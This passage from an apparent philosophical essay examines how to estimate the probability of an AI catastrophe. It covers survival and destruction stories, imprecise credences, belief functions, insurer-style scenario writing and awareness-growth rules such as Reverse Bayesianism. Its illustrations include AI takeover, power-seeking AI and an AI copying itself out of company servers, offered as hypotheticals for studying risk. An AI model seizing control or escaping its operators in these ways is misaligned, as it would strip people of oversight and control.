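|---|---|---|
| The friend attends | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Destruction, for the pessimist | 0.656 | 0.638 |
| Destruction, for the moderate optimist | 0.0625 | 0.013 |

Omissions barely affect the pessimist's and the host's estimates. For the moderate optimist, the probability of destruction is the small remainder after all the listed ways of surviving, so a small omission removes most of it. Cappelen and colleagues say that their stories capture "most of the main ways" that humanity plausibly survives. Even if that is true, the moderate optimist's estimate could be nearly five times too high.

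The other problem is knowing whether a list is any good. Most of us have seen many people skip parties and heard their reasons, so we have a fair idea of how often the reason is a surprise, but nobody has seen whether a civilisation survives superhuman AI. A closer comparison would be inviting a stranger, in a country whose customs you don't know, to a kind of event that has never taken place. You could list reasons the stranger might stay away, but you would have little basis for calling an unlisted reason bizarre.

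The concession also doesn't match the paper's conclusion. An upper bound of 6.25% is compatible with a true figure of 1%, so it can't show that the risk is *at least* 5%. To support that claim, Cappelen and colleagues must either be right to doubt that there are large omissions or have evidence of another kind.

### Pairing an upper bound with a lower one

Dung proposes to get that evidence from the traditional approach, in which people argue that AI will cause a catastrophe in some particular way. Each such argument leaves out other routes to catastrophe. An argument about misaligned AI, for example, leaves out deliberate misuse by people. Each therefore gives a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe by any route. Adding the probabilities of several "destruction stories" raises the bound, with each story counted only in cases where the earlier ones haven't happened.

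Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe from misaligned AI a probability of 0.02, and a catastrophe from misuse a probability of 0.01 if misaligned AI hasn't already caused one. The total is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 0.03. If she also accepts the moderate optimist's figures for survival, which total 0.9375, she can put the overall probability of catastrophe between 0.03 and 0.0625. The gap of 0.0325 between these bounds is the probability of futures she hasn't described, and she doesn't have to say whether they end in catastrophe.

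The probabilities of different destruction stories can be added together only if the stories don't overlap. The organisers of a 2026 project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers to the field, tried to prevent overlap by building a tree of scenarios. According to *We made a map of the Doom Debate*, the scenarios on each level of the tree are mutually exclusive, and each is given a likelihood and a likelihood of doom if it happens. Multiplying each pair and adding the results gives a lower bound on the likelihood of doom if the tree is incomplete.

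Dung says that the combined method justifies a range "without any blindspots", even when important stories are missing from both lists. This is true of missing stories, but a misjudged story can make either bound wrong. Suppose the evidence supports a failure chance of 0.8 for alignment, but the moderate optimist assigned 0.5. With the right figure, her product would have been 0.5³ × 0.8 = 0.10. Multiplying by another 0.8 for the overlooked standoff gives a probability of destruction of 0.08, which is still above her supposed upper bound of 0.0625. The product is guaranteed to be an upper bound only if her failure chances, taken together, are not too low.

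Errors in the other direction make the bound looser, but it still holds. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc argues that the case against the alignment story is weak. Nation-states have conflicting goals and plan for the long term, but we don't conclude from this alone that they will destroy humanity. He makes a similar point about "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power. A father needs some power to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always want more, let alone seek it however much it harms others. Cappelen and colleagues answer that states deter each other because they are roughly comparable in strength, whereas humans might be unable to deter a far more powerful AI. If Svarc is right, alignment is less likely to fail than the paper suggests, and the true probability is further below the bound.

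The lower bound, by contrast, fails if the forecaster overestimates how probable her stories are. This is an easy mistake, because detail makes a story more vivid and therefore more believable, even though each added detail makes it less probable.

Dung suggests a test that would catch some of these mistakes. If the lower bound comes out above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong, as when a forecaster's destruction stories add up to 0.10 but her survival stories leave only 0.0625 for destruction. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, especially if one person made both. A pessimist will overrate the destruction stories and underrate the survival stories, so her two bounds may be consistent even though both are too high.

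### Credences that come in sets

The forecaster with a range from 0.03 to 0.0625 has kept the two-way partition but no longer assigns a single overall probability. Philosophers call such an opinion an imprecise credence and represent it by a set of probability assignments, each of which obeys the ordinary rules of probability.

In every member of the set, P(C) + P(not-C) = 1, so if P(C) runs from 0.03 to 0.0625, P(not-C) runs from 0.9375 to 0.97. The two lowest values add up to 0.9675 rather than 1 because they come from different members. The forecaster therefore firmly supports catastrophe to degree 0.03 and its absence to degree 0.9375. The remaining 0.0325 is the difference between her highest and lowest values for P(C).

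The argument from guaranteed losses doesn't count against her either. On a common reading of imprecise credences, she is willing to pay up to $3 for a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe and up to $93.75 for one that pays $100 if there isn't. If she buys both at those prices, she spends $96.75 and is sure to get $100 back. At prices between $3 and $6.25, she has no firm view about whether the catastrophe ticket is a good buy.

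When evidence arrives, she updates every member of the set by conditionalisation. The good test results in the last section could leave a credence of 10% anywhere from 2.4% to 10%, depending on how much of catastrophe belongs to unconceived routes. If she has no grounds for deciding that share, she can keep the whole range. The result is odd, because she started with a single number, got good news, and ended up with a less definite opinion.

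### Support for a catastrophe and support against it

Lohn's brief, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in May 2026, uses a different mathematical tool, known as belief functions or Dempster–Shafer theory. He uses "Belief" to mean the strength of the evidence for a proposition. On his half-seen die, with one star and two blanks visible, the Belief in a star is 1/6. "Plausibility" is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against the proposition, so the Plausibility of a star is 1 − 2/6 = 4/6. The chance of rolling a star must lie between 1/6 and 4/6.

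The Belief in "no star" is 2/6. Together the two Beliefs add up to 1/2, and the other half reflects the three unseen faces. In another of Lohn's examples, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony supports his guilt to degree 0.8 but does not support his innocence to degree 0.2, because if she is unreliable, her testimony is not evidence either way.

Lohn drops the rule that support for the two sides must add up to one, but he still relies on the two-way partition when he subtracts the Belief in "no star" from 1 to get the Plausibility of a star.

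He wants two numbers because one can leave out too much. He converts an expert's triplet (certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance) into a probability of catastrophe by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. The triplets 0.25, 0.75, 0 and 0.001, 0.003, 0.996 both give 0.25, although the second describes someone who knows almost nothing.

He uses the same method to reconsider the sceptics and the worried participants, whose estimates differed by a factor of 250. He invented the figures in this table because nobody asked the participants for triplets.

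| | Certain of catastrophe | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| Worried participants | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 | 0.9985 |

On these numbers, both groups would see equally strong evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know. Lohn doubts that the groups thought this way. The worried participants were impressed by cases in which more intelligent species had driven others extinct, and the sceptics by how long sweeping changes tend to take, which suggests that they differed on the evidence for a catastrophe as well as the evidence against it.

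His conversion formula is also somewhat suspect. It assumes the hidden faces resemble the visible ones, which is reasonable if the visible faces are a random sample. But people have examined the AI scenarios that were easiest to think of or most alarming to read about, and there is no reason to expect the same proportion of catastrophes among the rest.

Another difficulty is finding anything in AI that corresponds to a blank face. Evidence that a takeover would fail rules out one route to catastrophe but leaves all the others open, including those nobody has conceived, so by itself it adds nothing to the certainty of "no catastrophe". Evidence of a permanent technical plateau would add to that certainty, because a plateau would block every route that needs extremely powerful AI. In Lohn's scheme, survival stories can therefore support "no catastrophe" in a way that refuting destruction stories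 can't.

The scheme is less tidy when it combines several people's opinions. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the combined Belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32, and its Plausibility is 1, because neither expert has any evidence against it. If they represent confidence that there will be no catastrophe, the experts partly contradict each other, and the result depends on how the combination rule treats the contradiction. Dempster's rule discards it and rescales what is left, which gives a Belief of 0.042. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

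So the same two stated opinions can combine into a Belief of 3%, 4% or 32%. Lohn acknowledges that such "strange and varied outcomes" are an important shortcoming and warns that Belief and Plausibility don't always work as bounds on a probability when they come from combining conflicting evidence. He also admits that asking experts how strong the evidence is may be no more accurate than asking them for a probability. He recommends continuing to ask for the probability, and also asking how strong the evidence is on each side.

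### Going out to look for the missing scenarios

An interval records how much a forecaster may have left out, but doesn't help her find it. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose an organised way to look. They sort catastrophic events into those people have observed, those people have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Events can move from the last group into the others, and writing stories is meant to speed this up.

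Carpenter and colleagues base their proposal on an exercise that American insurers already carry out. Under a federal terrorism insurance programme, insurers estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. In one case, a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with the wind blowing from the south-west. Carpenter and colleagues want an agency to write equally specific stories about AI. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in twenty New York subway cars. A separate group of experienced underwriters would then estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The agency would publish the story with a revised estimate of the total risk, then start on another story.

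The writers and underwriters are kept separate because people who have just written a frightening story are badly placed to judge how likely it is. The underwriters are free to give it a probability close to zero.

In the paper's mathematical model, the gain comes from events that an analyst without such a process would probably overlook. If an imagined event has an annual rate λ and an average cost ξ, and the analyst would notice it with probability π, her estimate of annual losses is too low by (1 − π) × λ × ξ on average. In a made-up example, an event happens once in a hundred years and costs $50 billion, and she has a 20% chance of noticing it. Her estimate is then too low by an average of 0.8 × 0.01 × $50 billion, or $400 million a year.

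The revised estimate covers only what people have observed or imagined, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge. They also see a risk that a team that has written many stories will grow overconfident and underestimate what remains, while someone who has written none might assume that the unknown part is very large. The underwriters' figures also have no outside check, since the events haven't happened. The lack of a check is tolerable for car bombs, where engineers understand blasts and insurers know what buildings cost, but much less so for the end of human control over civilisation.

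Carpenter and colleagues claim more than they need to when they suggest that probabilities lose much of their meaning if we can't list the possible outcomes. They have in mind a full distribution of losses, which does require knowing something about what could go wrong. A forecaster can assign a probability to catastrophe without any stories, but the stories would help her choose it.

The stories would help more if some of them ended well. Each new and credible destruction story raises Dung's lower bound, and each new survival story reduces his upper bound, so a programme that produced only disaster stories would raise the lower bound and leave the upper bound unchanged. The paper partly corrects this by calling for stories with a turning point at which somebody could have prevented the catastrophe, such as a monitoring system that flags the terrorist's questions to the AI and prompts a search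 of nearby laboratories.

### When a range is too wide to use

Suppose a government is considering an expensive safety measure that is worth adopting only if the probability of catastrophe is above some threshold. A forecaster's range of 3% to 6.25% is enough to decide the matter if the threshold is 1% or 10%, but not if it is 5%, which falls inside the range. For the worried participants in Lohn's invented example, the range runs from 0.05% to 99.85%, which includes almost any threshold a government might care about.

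Plausibility, the top of the range, is high whenever there is little evidence *against* a claim, so it is high for almost any claim about which people know nothing. That makes it a poor basis for caution, though Lohn thinks high Plausibility figures could motivate more aggressive policy. With the same triplet, the Plausibility of *no* catastrophe is 0.9995. The claim that the safety measure would itself cause a catastrophe, perhaps by handing control of AI to a reckless government, might also have a Plausibility close to 1. A government that acted on every high Plausibility would then have to both adopt the measure and avoid it.

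Another response is to wait for evidence to narrow the range, but this works only if the range was not too wide at the start. Suppose a forecaster is so unsure that she begins with every probability of catastrophe between 0 and 1, and then sees evidence that is nine times as likely if no catastrophe is coming. A starting value of 0.5 falls to 0.1, but 0.99 falls only to 0.92, and 0.9999 stays above 0.999. Some starting value still leads to any probability she names, however high, so her range stays the same, and a hundred more observations of that kind would not change it.

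To learn anything, she has to exclude the extreme values at the start and justify where she draws the line. People hoped to avoid that sort of judgement by giving up the single number, though this one is less demanding because "between 1% and 30%" is easier to defend than "10%". In a close case, the official who receives the range must still decide whether to adopt the measure, and either choice treats the probability as lying on one side of the threshold.

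## Whether a newly conceived scenario should change the overall probability

When a forecaster hears of a scenario she had never considered, the rules of probability require only that her new credences add up to one, so her overall probability of catastrophe could rise, fall or stay the same. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø published the best-known proposal for narrowing the choice, which they called Reverse Bayesianism.

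### Keeping the old ratios

Reverse Bayesianism is the rule that awareness growth should leave the ratios between old credences unchanged. If A and B are incompatible propositions that both had some credence, then

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

where P stands for the person's credences before the new idea and P⁺ for her credences after it. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, illustrates the rule with a weather example from the philosopher Richard Bradley. Someone gives cold rain a credence of 0.4 and cold snow a credence of 0.1, and then it occurs to her that the day might be misty. She has to take some credence away from the old possibilities to make room for mist, but cold rain should still be four times as likely as cold snow.

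A person who thinks of a new possibility scales down the probabilities of the old ones in proportion. This is the reverse of conditionalisation, in which she rules out a possibility and scales up the rest in proportion. Thinking of mist, for example, seems to give her no reason to change how likely she considers rain relative to snow.

Suppose the rule covers both "catastrophe" and "not a catastrophe", with credences of 0.10 and 0.90. It would then keep their ratio at 1 to 9, and because the two credences must add up to one, no new idea could ever change the overall probability. Steele and Stefánsson restrict the rule to basic propositions, which contain no "not", because otherwise it couldn't properly accommodate an expansion.

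The restriction makes the rule depend on vocabulary, since a proposition that is basic in one language may be compound in another. Steele and Stefánsson accept this because, in their model, a person's basic propositions determine her possibilities. But "catastrophe" contains no "not" either, so a forecaster still has to ask whether it is a basic idea for her or just her name for the one disaster she has in mind.

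### One discovery and two totals

Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.10 to a sudden takeover and 0.90 to a "managed future", in which people stay in charge of AI. She then thinks of a slow loss of human influence, counts it as a catastrophe and gives it 0.20.

If her old figures covered only the scenarios on her list, the probabilities of the two old scenarios now total 0.80. Reverse Bayesianism gives the takeover 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 and the managed future 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. The probability of catastrophe is now 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.28.

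But 0.10 may already have been her credence in catastrophe by any route, with a takeover being the route she could describe. In that case the 0.10 already included the slow loss, and the total can stay the same. She can't give the slow loss 0.20 without raising the total, because a part can't be more probable than the whole. She can still keep her view of how the two routes compare. In the first calculation the slow loss was 2.5 times as likely as a takeover, and dividing 0.10 in that proportion gives about 0.07 for the slow loss and 0.03 for a takeover.

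| | If the old figures covered only listed scenarios | If 0.10 covered every route |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Slow loss of influence | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| **Catastrophe by any route** | **0.28** | **0.10** |
| **Not a catastrophe** | **0.72** | **0.90** |

Both columns start from a forecaster who would have told a survey "10%". They differ because the number was about different things.

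Reverse Bayesianism also doesn't specify how much credence a new scenario should get. On the first reading, any new scenario she takes seriously changes her total. If she gives it a credence of n, the total rises from 0.10 to 0.10 + 0.90n if the scenario is a catastrophe, and falls to 0.10 × (1 − n) if it isn't. Five new catastrophe scenarios in a row, each given 0.05 when she thinks of it, would raise the total from 0.10 to about 0.30, though much of that rise might reflect what people choose to write about.

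### The singer in the shower and the coin

Two examples from Mahtani help show when each answer is right. In the first, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat. You hear someone singing in the shower, and you assign a probability of 0.5 to it being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob. Since Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, you also assign 0.5 to "the singer is a tenant". Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant.

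Reverse Bayesianism fails here if it applies to all the basic propositions. "Landlord" and "tenant" must keep their ratio, and since one of them must be true (no other kind of singer has occurred to you), both stay at 0.5. "Landlord" and "Bob" must keep their ratio too, so "Bob" also stays at 0.5. The other tenant is left with a probability of 0, which means you have to be certain that he isn't singing even though you can think of him.

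The forecaster is in the same position if "takeover", "managed future" and "catastrophe" are all basic for her. Keeping every ratio would fix both catastrophe and takeover at 0.10, leaving zero for the slow loss. To give the slow loss any probability, she has to change at least one ratio.

In the shower case, Mahtani thinks it natural to raise the probability of "tenant" relative to "landlord". With three possible singers and no reason to favor any of them, you might give each a third, and the probability that a tenant is singing would rise from 1/2 to 2/3. This is like the forecaster's move to 0.28.

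The second example, the toss of a fair ten-pence coin, has the same structure. You give heads 0.5 and tails 0.5, and because you think the tails side always shows a lion, you also give "lion" 0.5. You then become aware that some ten-pence coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. This time nobody would raise the probability of tails above 0.5. Some of the credence in "lion" moves to "Stonehenge" instead, just as some credence moved away from the takeover in the right-hand column of the table.

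Since the two cases are formally alike, no rule that uses only the old credences and the relations between the propositions can give the right answer in both. The difference is that you gave tails 0.5 because the coin was fair, regardless of the design on that side, whereas you gave "tenant" 0.5 only because you had counted the people you could think of. Mahtani concludes that a model of awareness growth must take into account a person's dispositions towards propositions she hasn't yet considered.

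How much the forecaster should change her 0.10 depends on how she arrived at it. If she compared AI with other powerful technologies and asked how often such things go badly wrong, her estimate didn't depend on listing specific routes to catastrophe, so a new route gives her little reason to change it. If she considered only takeovers and then labelled the result "catastrophe", she left out other routes, and learning of one should raise her estimate. Many real estimates probably mix the two methods, in which case the total should rise, but by less.

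### When the new idea bears on the old ones

In the cases so far, the new scenario could take credence from the old ones but did not change their relative probabilities. Sometimes it changes those too, and Steele and Stefánsson use three examples of this to argue against Reverse Bayesianism.

Nineteenth-century physicists had never considered special relativity, but they could still have had views about whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's speed. When Einstein presented the theory and they came to accept it, their relative confidence in the two answers changed.

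In the second case, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You become convinced they are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Someone then suggests they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday. An affair now seems less likely relative to a warm friendship, because what you saw could have an innocent explanation.

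The third case matters most for the two-way partition because it only splits your old possibilities more finely, adding nothing outside them. For example, you are wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, and you realise that its language could be easy or difficult. You expect easy language because you know the cinema's owner is simple-minded, and you associate easy language with thrillers. You therefore become more confident that the film is a thriller.

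A forecaster could do the same with a complete partition. Suppose her credence in a takeover is 0.10 when it occurs to her that the most capable AI systems could be copies of one model or many different models. From what she already knows of the industry, she gives copies a probability of 0.8. She thinks a takeover has a probability of 0.2 if the systems are copies, because copies could coordinate easily, and 0.05 if they aren't. Her credence should then rise to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.17, even though her two categories, takeover and no takeover, already covered every future.

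Defenders of Reverse Bayesianism can reply that she merely corrected some careless reasoning, since she had the facts about the industry all along. Steele and Stefánsson agree that she had most of what she needed, but she lacked the distinction that connected the facts to the conclusion, and getting it was a growth in awareness. Defenders could also say that "takeover" expresses a new proposition once she has drawn the distinction, so no old ratio has changed. That would save the rule but make it trivial, because if every new idea replaces all the old propositions, there are no old ratios left to preserve.

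A better defence separates the growth in her awareness, which leaves the ratios unchanged, from the ordinary learning that follows. (Roussos also divides the process into stages.) *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) develops such a model and points out that a person can obey Reverse Bayesianism even though the beliefs we observe afterwards don't fit it, because by then she has also updated conventionally.

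The forecaster's first step gives her probabilities of 0.08 for a takeover, 0.20 for the slow loss and 0.72 for the managed future. Suppose the article where she read about the slow loss also reported evidence that was twice as likely given either catastrophe as given the managed future. Conditionalising on that evidence changes her probabilities to about 0.13, 0.31 and 0.56. She has broken no rule, even though the ratio of takeover to managed future has doubled from 1:9 to 2:9.

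This sensibly describes someone who reads an article full of data, but it fits the film example less well, because in that example you learn nothing after drawing the distinction. Steele and Stefánsson call the supposed second step an "odd, spontaneous learning event", and it does look like something added to preserve the rule.

Discovering that one has missed something can also be informative in itself. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont 2020) describes a person who is fairly sure he understands a situation, sees someone else acting strangely, and concludes that she is irrational. He then becomes aware of a fact he had never considered. Even if this fact doesn't explain her behaviour, he now knows that his picture was incomplete, so he should think it more likely that she has a good reason. A sceptic who had attributed other people's alarm about AI to irrationality might reason similarly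 when she first learns of a route to catastrophe she hadn't considered. Her overall probability of catastrophe could then rise by more than the probability she gives to that route.

### Holding fixed how things were before

A weaker rule might survive these cases. Steele and Stefánsson call it Awareness Rigidity:

P⁺(A | T*) = P(A)

Here T* is the part of the new possibility space that contains the forecaster's old possibilities. Under the rule, if she supposes that T* is true, she should have the same credences as before. For our first forecaster, T* is "takeover or managed future", and 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.72) = 0.10, as the rule requires.

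The rule works well for relativity. Suppose a physicist who knew only Newton's theory was 90% confident that the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion. He then learns of Einstein's theory, which says it doesn't, and gives that theory a credence of 50%. His confidence that the speed depends on motion falls to 45%, which violates Reverse Bayesianism. But his confidence assuming Newton was right is still 90%, so he has obeyed Awareness Rigidity.

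The rule fails for the film. When a new distinction splits all the old possibilities, nothing lies outside them, so T* is everything and the rule forbids any change. Yet it seemed reasonable to become more confident that the film was a thriller. The rule also fails for the coin. If "heads" stays at 0.5 while "lion" falls to 0.4 and "Stonehenge" gets 0.1, then the probability of a lion, given that the coin shows heads or a lion, is 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44, rather than the 0.5 the rule requires.

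Applied to AI, Awareness Rigidity would rule out the right-hand column of the table for a forecaster who had treated "takeover" and "catastrophe" as equivalent. Her credence in a takeover, given either a takeover or a managed future, would be 0.03 / 0.93, or about 3%, but the rule requires 10%. The rule would forbid her to keep her total probability of catastrophe at 0.10 even if she had excellent grounds for it, as the person who knows that the coin is fair does.

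Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule of this sort governs awareness growth, though they leave open whether Awareness Rigidity might hold for pure expansions. They still use Reverse Bayesianism to describe cases in which a new idea is irrelevant to the comparison between two old ones. For example, hearing that a landlord might sell your flat shouldn't change your view of whether the neighbours will be noisy. Similarly, hearing about the slow loss probably shouldn't change a forecaster's view of whether a takeover, if one happens, would come before or after 2050.

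### When old credences lose their authority

Pettigrew reaches a similar conclusion by another route in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*. He considers six arguments for conditionalisation, which all support the same rule when a person learns new evidence, and finds that they no longer all support the same rule when she has a new idea.

Some of these arguments compare plans for revising one's beliefs by how well each can be expected to turn out. That calculation requires credences in the things one might learn. A person can have credences about future evidence, such as the result of tomorrow's test, but not about specific ideas she hasn't had, because wondering about an idea requires already having it. These arguments therefore put no limits on the credences she adopts after a new idea occurs to her, a result Pettigrew calls "Anything Goes".

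Other arguments use a person's old credences to judge which new ones would be best. When a new idea only refines the old possibilities, the old credences come out best, so she should keep them, a rule called "Conservatism". When the idea expands the possibilities, she learns that her old ones weren't exhaustive, and she can't begin the calculation. A third pair of arguments, discussed below, supports a requirement on averages.

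Pettigrew thinks Conservatism is too strict. Suppose you know nothing about your friend Jan's politics and assign a probability of 1/3 each to liberal, centrist and conservative. You then learn there are two kinds of liberal, the ordoliberal and the classical liberal. You might reasonably change to 1/4 each, because you would have chosen that if you had known of all four positions at the start. The probability that Jan is some kind of liberal then rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

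This example relies on equal shares, which have the weakness described earlier. If centrists and conservatives had also come in two kinds each, "liberal" would have stayed at 1/3. But Pettigrew's explanation doesn't need equal shares. He says that a person's old credences guide her only while they keep their "normative authority", and that they tend to lose it when she realises she would have started with different credences had she known of the new possibility. Usually only related credences lose it, so learning of a new political position may unsettle her views about Jan without affecting her views about the number of white rhinos.

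The forecaster can apply this by asking what probability she would have given catastrophe if she had known about the slow-loss scenario from the start. If she would still have said 0.10, she can keep her estimate at 0.10.

Sometimes a forecaster has to change her probabilities when she conceives of a new scenario. If her credences are 0.10 in a takeover and 0.90 in a managed future, she would pay $10 for a ticket worth $100 if there is a takeover and $90 for one worth $100 if the future is managed. She breaks even if either happens, but loses $100 if people slowly lose their influence instead. Once she is aware of this third possibility, she can see that her bets might lose money and can't make any. She would avoid this problem if her first ticket paid out on any catastrophe and her second on anything else, because one of them would always pay out.

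Pettigrew holds that no norm governs when credences lose their authority, which he treats as a matter of psychology. Two people with the same evidence and the same credence of 0.10 could read about the slow loss, and one could move to 0.28 while the other stayed at 0.10, without either being irrational. That may be right about rationality, but an official who has to use their forecasts will want some way to assess them. She can at least ask each of them what evidence the original 0.10 was based on, since some answers will be better than others.

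### How people revise in experiments

People often seem to preserve ratios, whether or not they should. In *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025) studied how people change their beliefs when something they hadn't foreseen actually happens. Suppose someone has watched draws from an urn and thinks white marbles are twice as common as black ones. Then a red marble comes out. Such a test checks whether they give red some probability and still think white is twice as common as black, as a person who follows Reverse Bayesianism would.

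Becker and colleagues found no systematic departure from the rule when the changed world kept elements of the old one. But when participants faced a possible change of regime, they eventually replaced their model of the old world with a completely different one. The second result fits Pettigrew's picture of credences losing their authority, though it concerns what people do, not what they ought to do.

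*Reverse Bayesianism*, an earlier discussion paper from the same project, reports that participants in two pre-registered experiments didn't seem to expect an unknown event when it was reasonably unforeseeable. If forecasters are similar, someone who volunteers "10%" may have reserved nothing for routes she hasn't thought of, in which case her number belongs in the left-hand column of the table. In the survey of AI researchers described earlier, the median share for "other" scenarios was 20%, which suggests that people will reserve some probability for such routes if they are given a category for them.

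The participants in the experiments saw an unforeseen event occur, so they knew that it was possible and had some evidence of how common it was. The forecaster, by contrast, has only heard a scenario described, and she has to decide how much credence to give it without having seen it happen.

### Expecting to change one's mind

A forecaster who has been surprised before can expect to be surprised again, and this puts a limit on what she can coherently believe today. The limit is easiest to see with ordinary evidence. Suppose her credence in catastrophe is 0.10 and a major test of AI systems is due next year. She gives a 25% chance to a bad result, which would take her to 0.28, and a 75% chance to a good one, which would take her to 0.04. The average of her possible future credences, weighted by how likely she is to hold them, is

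0.25 × 0.28 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10

This average equals her present credence, as it must. If it were higher, she would already have reason to raise her credence. She may know which way her credence will probably move (here, down), but the unlikely large increase has to balance the likely small decrease.

So she can't think it too likely that she will become much more worried. A credence of 0.10 allows at most a 36% chance of reaching 0.28 next year, since 0.10 / 0.28 is about 0.36, and at most a 20% chance of reaching 0.50. People often violate this limit. Suppose she is 70% confident that the next generation of AI systems will be far more capable, and knows that seeing such systems would put her credence at 0.30, while otherwise it would be 0.10. Then her credence should already be 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.24. She can consistently keep a lower figure only if she thinks her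 later reaction would be a mistake, such as panic.

New ideas seem harder to fit into this scheme, because she can't list them in advance. But she doesn't have to. She only needs to predict what they will do to her credence in propositions she already understands, such as "catastrophe". Steele and Stefánsson therefore propose a principle they call Awareness Reflection. If a person expects that the only thing to happen to her will be a gain in awareness, her present credence should equal the average of those she expects to hold afterwards:

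P(C) = Σ P(she will come to hold Pᵢ⁺) × Pᵢ⁺(C), adding up over all the credences she might come to hold

Steele and Stefánsson support it with a betting argument, which is simplest for someone who is certain of her future credence. Suppose her credence in a catastrophe is 0.10 and she is sure that new ideas alone will raise it to 0.28. A bookmaker can give her $10 today for a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, and later sell it back to her for $28. She loses $18 whether or not a catastrophe happens. Their own version uses four bets and also covers people who aren't sure what they will come to believe.

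The principle doesn't apply if she expects her judgement to be disturbed, as it might be by drugs or by an experience that changes her whole way of thinking. The betting argument also doesn't apply to someone who has no credences about what she will later believe.

Where it does apply, Awareness Reflection is weaker than Reverse Bayesianism. In Steele and Stefánsson's example, you are planning a trip to the beach and give sun 0.4, cloud 0.4, and weather you haven't thought of 0.2. You expect that once you identify the third kind of weather, you will give sun and cloud either 0.6 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 0.6, with equal probability. The averages are still 0.4 and 0.4, so you are coherent even though you are certain that the ratio between sun and cloud will change.

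The principle still undermines the reading on which 0.10 covers only a list of scenarios. Suppose the forecaster has divided all her credence between a takeover, at 0.10, and a managed future, at 0.90. She expects to think of one new scenario next year that will deserve 0.20, and considers it equally likely to be a catastrophe or not. She plans to keep the ratio between her two old scenarios the same. Her probability of catastrophe will then be 0.28 if the new scenario is a catastrophe and 0.08 if it isn't. The average is 0.18, so her current 0.10 is too low.

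She would get the same 0.18 by setting aside a probability of 0.20 now for futures she hasn't thought of and assigning half of that probability to catastrophe, since 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.18. So someone who expects to have new ideas has a reason to keep a reserve, whether or not rationality requires everyone to have a catch-all. Her total will still move to 0.28 or 0.08 when the idea arrives, but she no longer expects it to rise on average.

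She does have to be careful about where the ideas come from. If she plans to read only about disasters and would add each one to her list at face value, she can foresee that her credence in catastrophe will rise steadily. She shouldn't raise it today to match, because the rise would come from her choice of reading. She should plan to give each new disaster less credence, to allow for the pleasant scenarios that nobody wrote up.

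Pettigrew thinks a closely related requirement rules out very little, because it constrains plans for revising probabilities, and almost any single revision could belong to an acceptable plan. A forecaster who jumps from 0.10 to 0.28 after reading about the slow loss may say that she would have dropped to 0.04 after reading a different idea, and nobody can prove otherwise. He is right about a single jump. But if ten new scenarios in a row have raised her probability and she expects the eleventh to do the same, she should either raise it now or be able to say what kind of discovery would sharply lower it.

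## How redefining a term can change the question without notice

A forecaster who raises her probability of catastrophe from 5% to 12% after reading about the slow loss of human influence may have changed her mind about the future or changed what she means by "catastrophe". If she used the word only for a sudden takeover before and now uses it for the slow loss too, her two figures are answers to different questions. This change of meaning is a hidden conceptual change if she or anyone reading her figures mistakes it for a change of belief about the same question.

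Defenders of the two-way partition say that "catastrophe or not" covers every future, however surprising. Critics can object that it only seems to, because people stretch the meaning of "catastrophe" whenever a surprise arrives. When somebody describes a future that nobody had in mind, people decide which side it belongs on and then say the partition covered it all along.

If the definition is fixed, this is a mistake. Suppose "catastrophe" means "an AI system suddenly seizes control". The slow loss then falls under "not a catastrophe" without any change to the definition. But "not a catastrophe" now includes something terrible, so people are tempted to widen the definition of "catastrophe" until it matches what they want to prevent.

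The objection is stronger when nobody fixed the definition. A forecaster who gave 5% to "catastrophe" without saying what she meant may have had no view about whether a slow loss would count, so whoever classifies such a loss later is partly deciding what her question was.

### Evidence, scenarios and meanings

A forecaster might raise her estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 12% because she gets new evidence, such as a report that an AI system has copied itself out of a company's servers. She might also think of a new scenario that her definition already covered, such as several AI systems seizing control together. Or she might change what she means by "catastrophe" by deciding that a slow loss of human influence should count. Someone who sees only the two estimates can't tell which of these happened.

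To find out, we can ask her for one more number, which is her present credence under the old definition. Let C be "catastrophe" as she used to define it and C′ be "catastrophe" as she defines it now. P stands for her old credences and P⁺ for her new ones. Then

P⁺(C′) − P(C) = [P⁺(C′) − P⁺(C)] + [P⁺(C) − P(C)]

The first bracket compares two definitions while holding her beliefs fixed, and the second compares her beliefs while holding the definition fixed. The equation is always true because P⁺(C) cancels.

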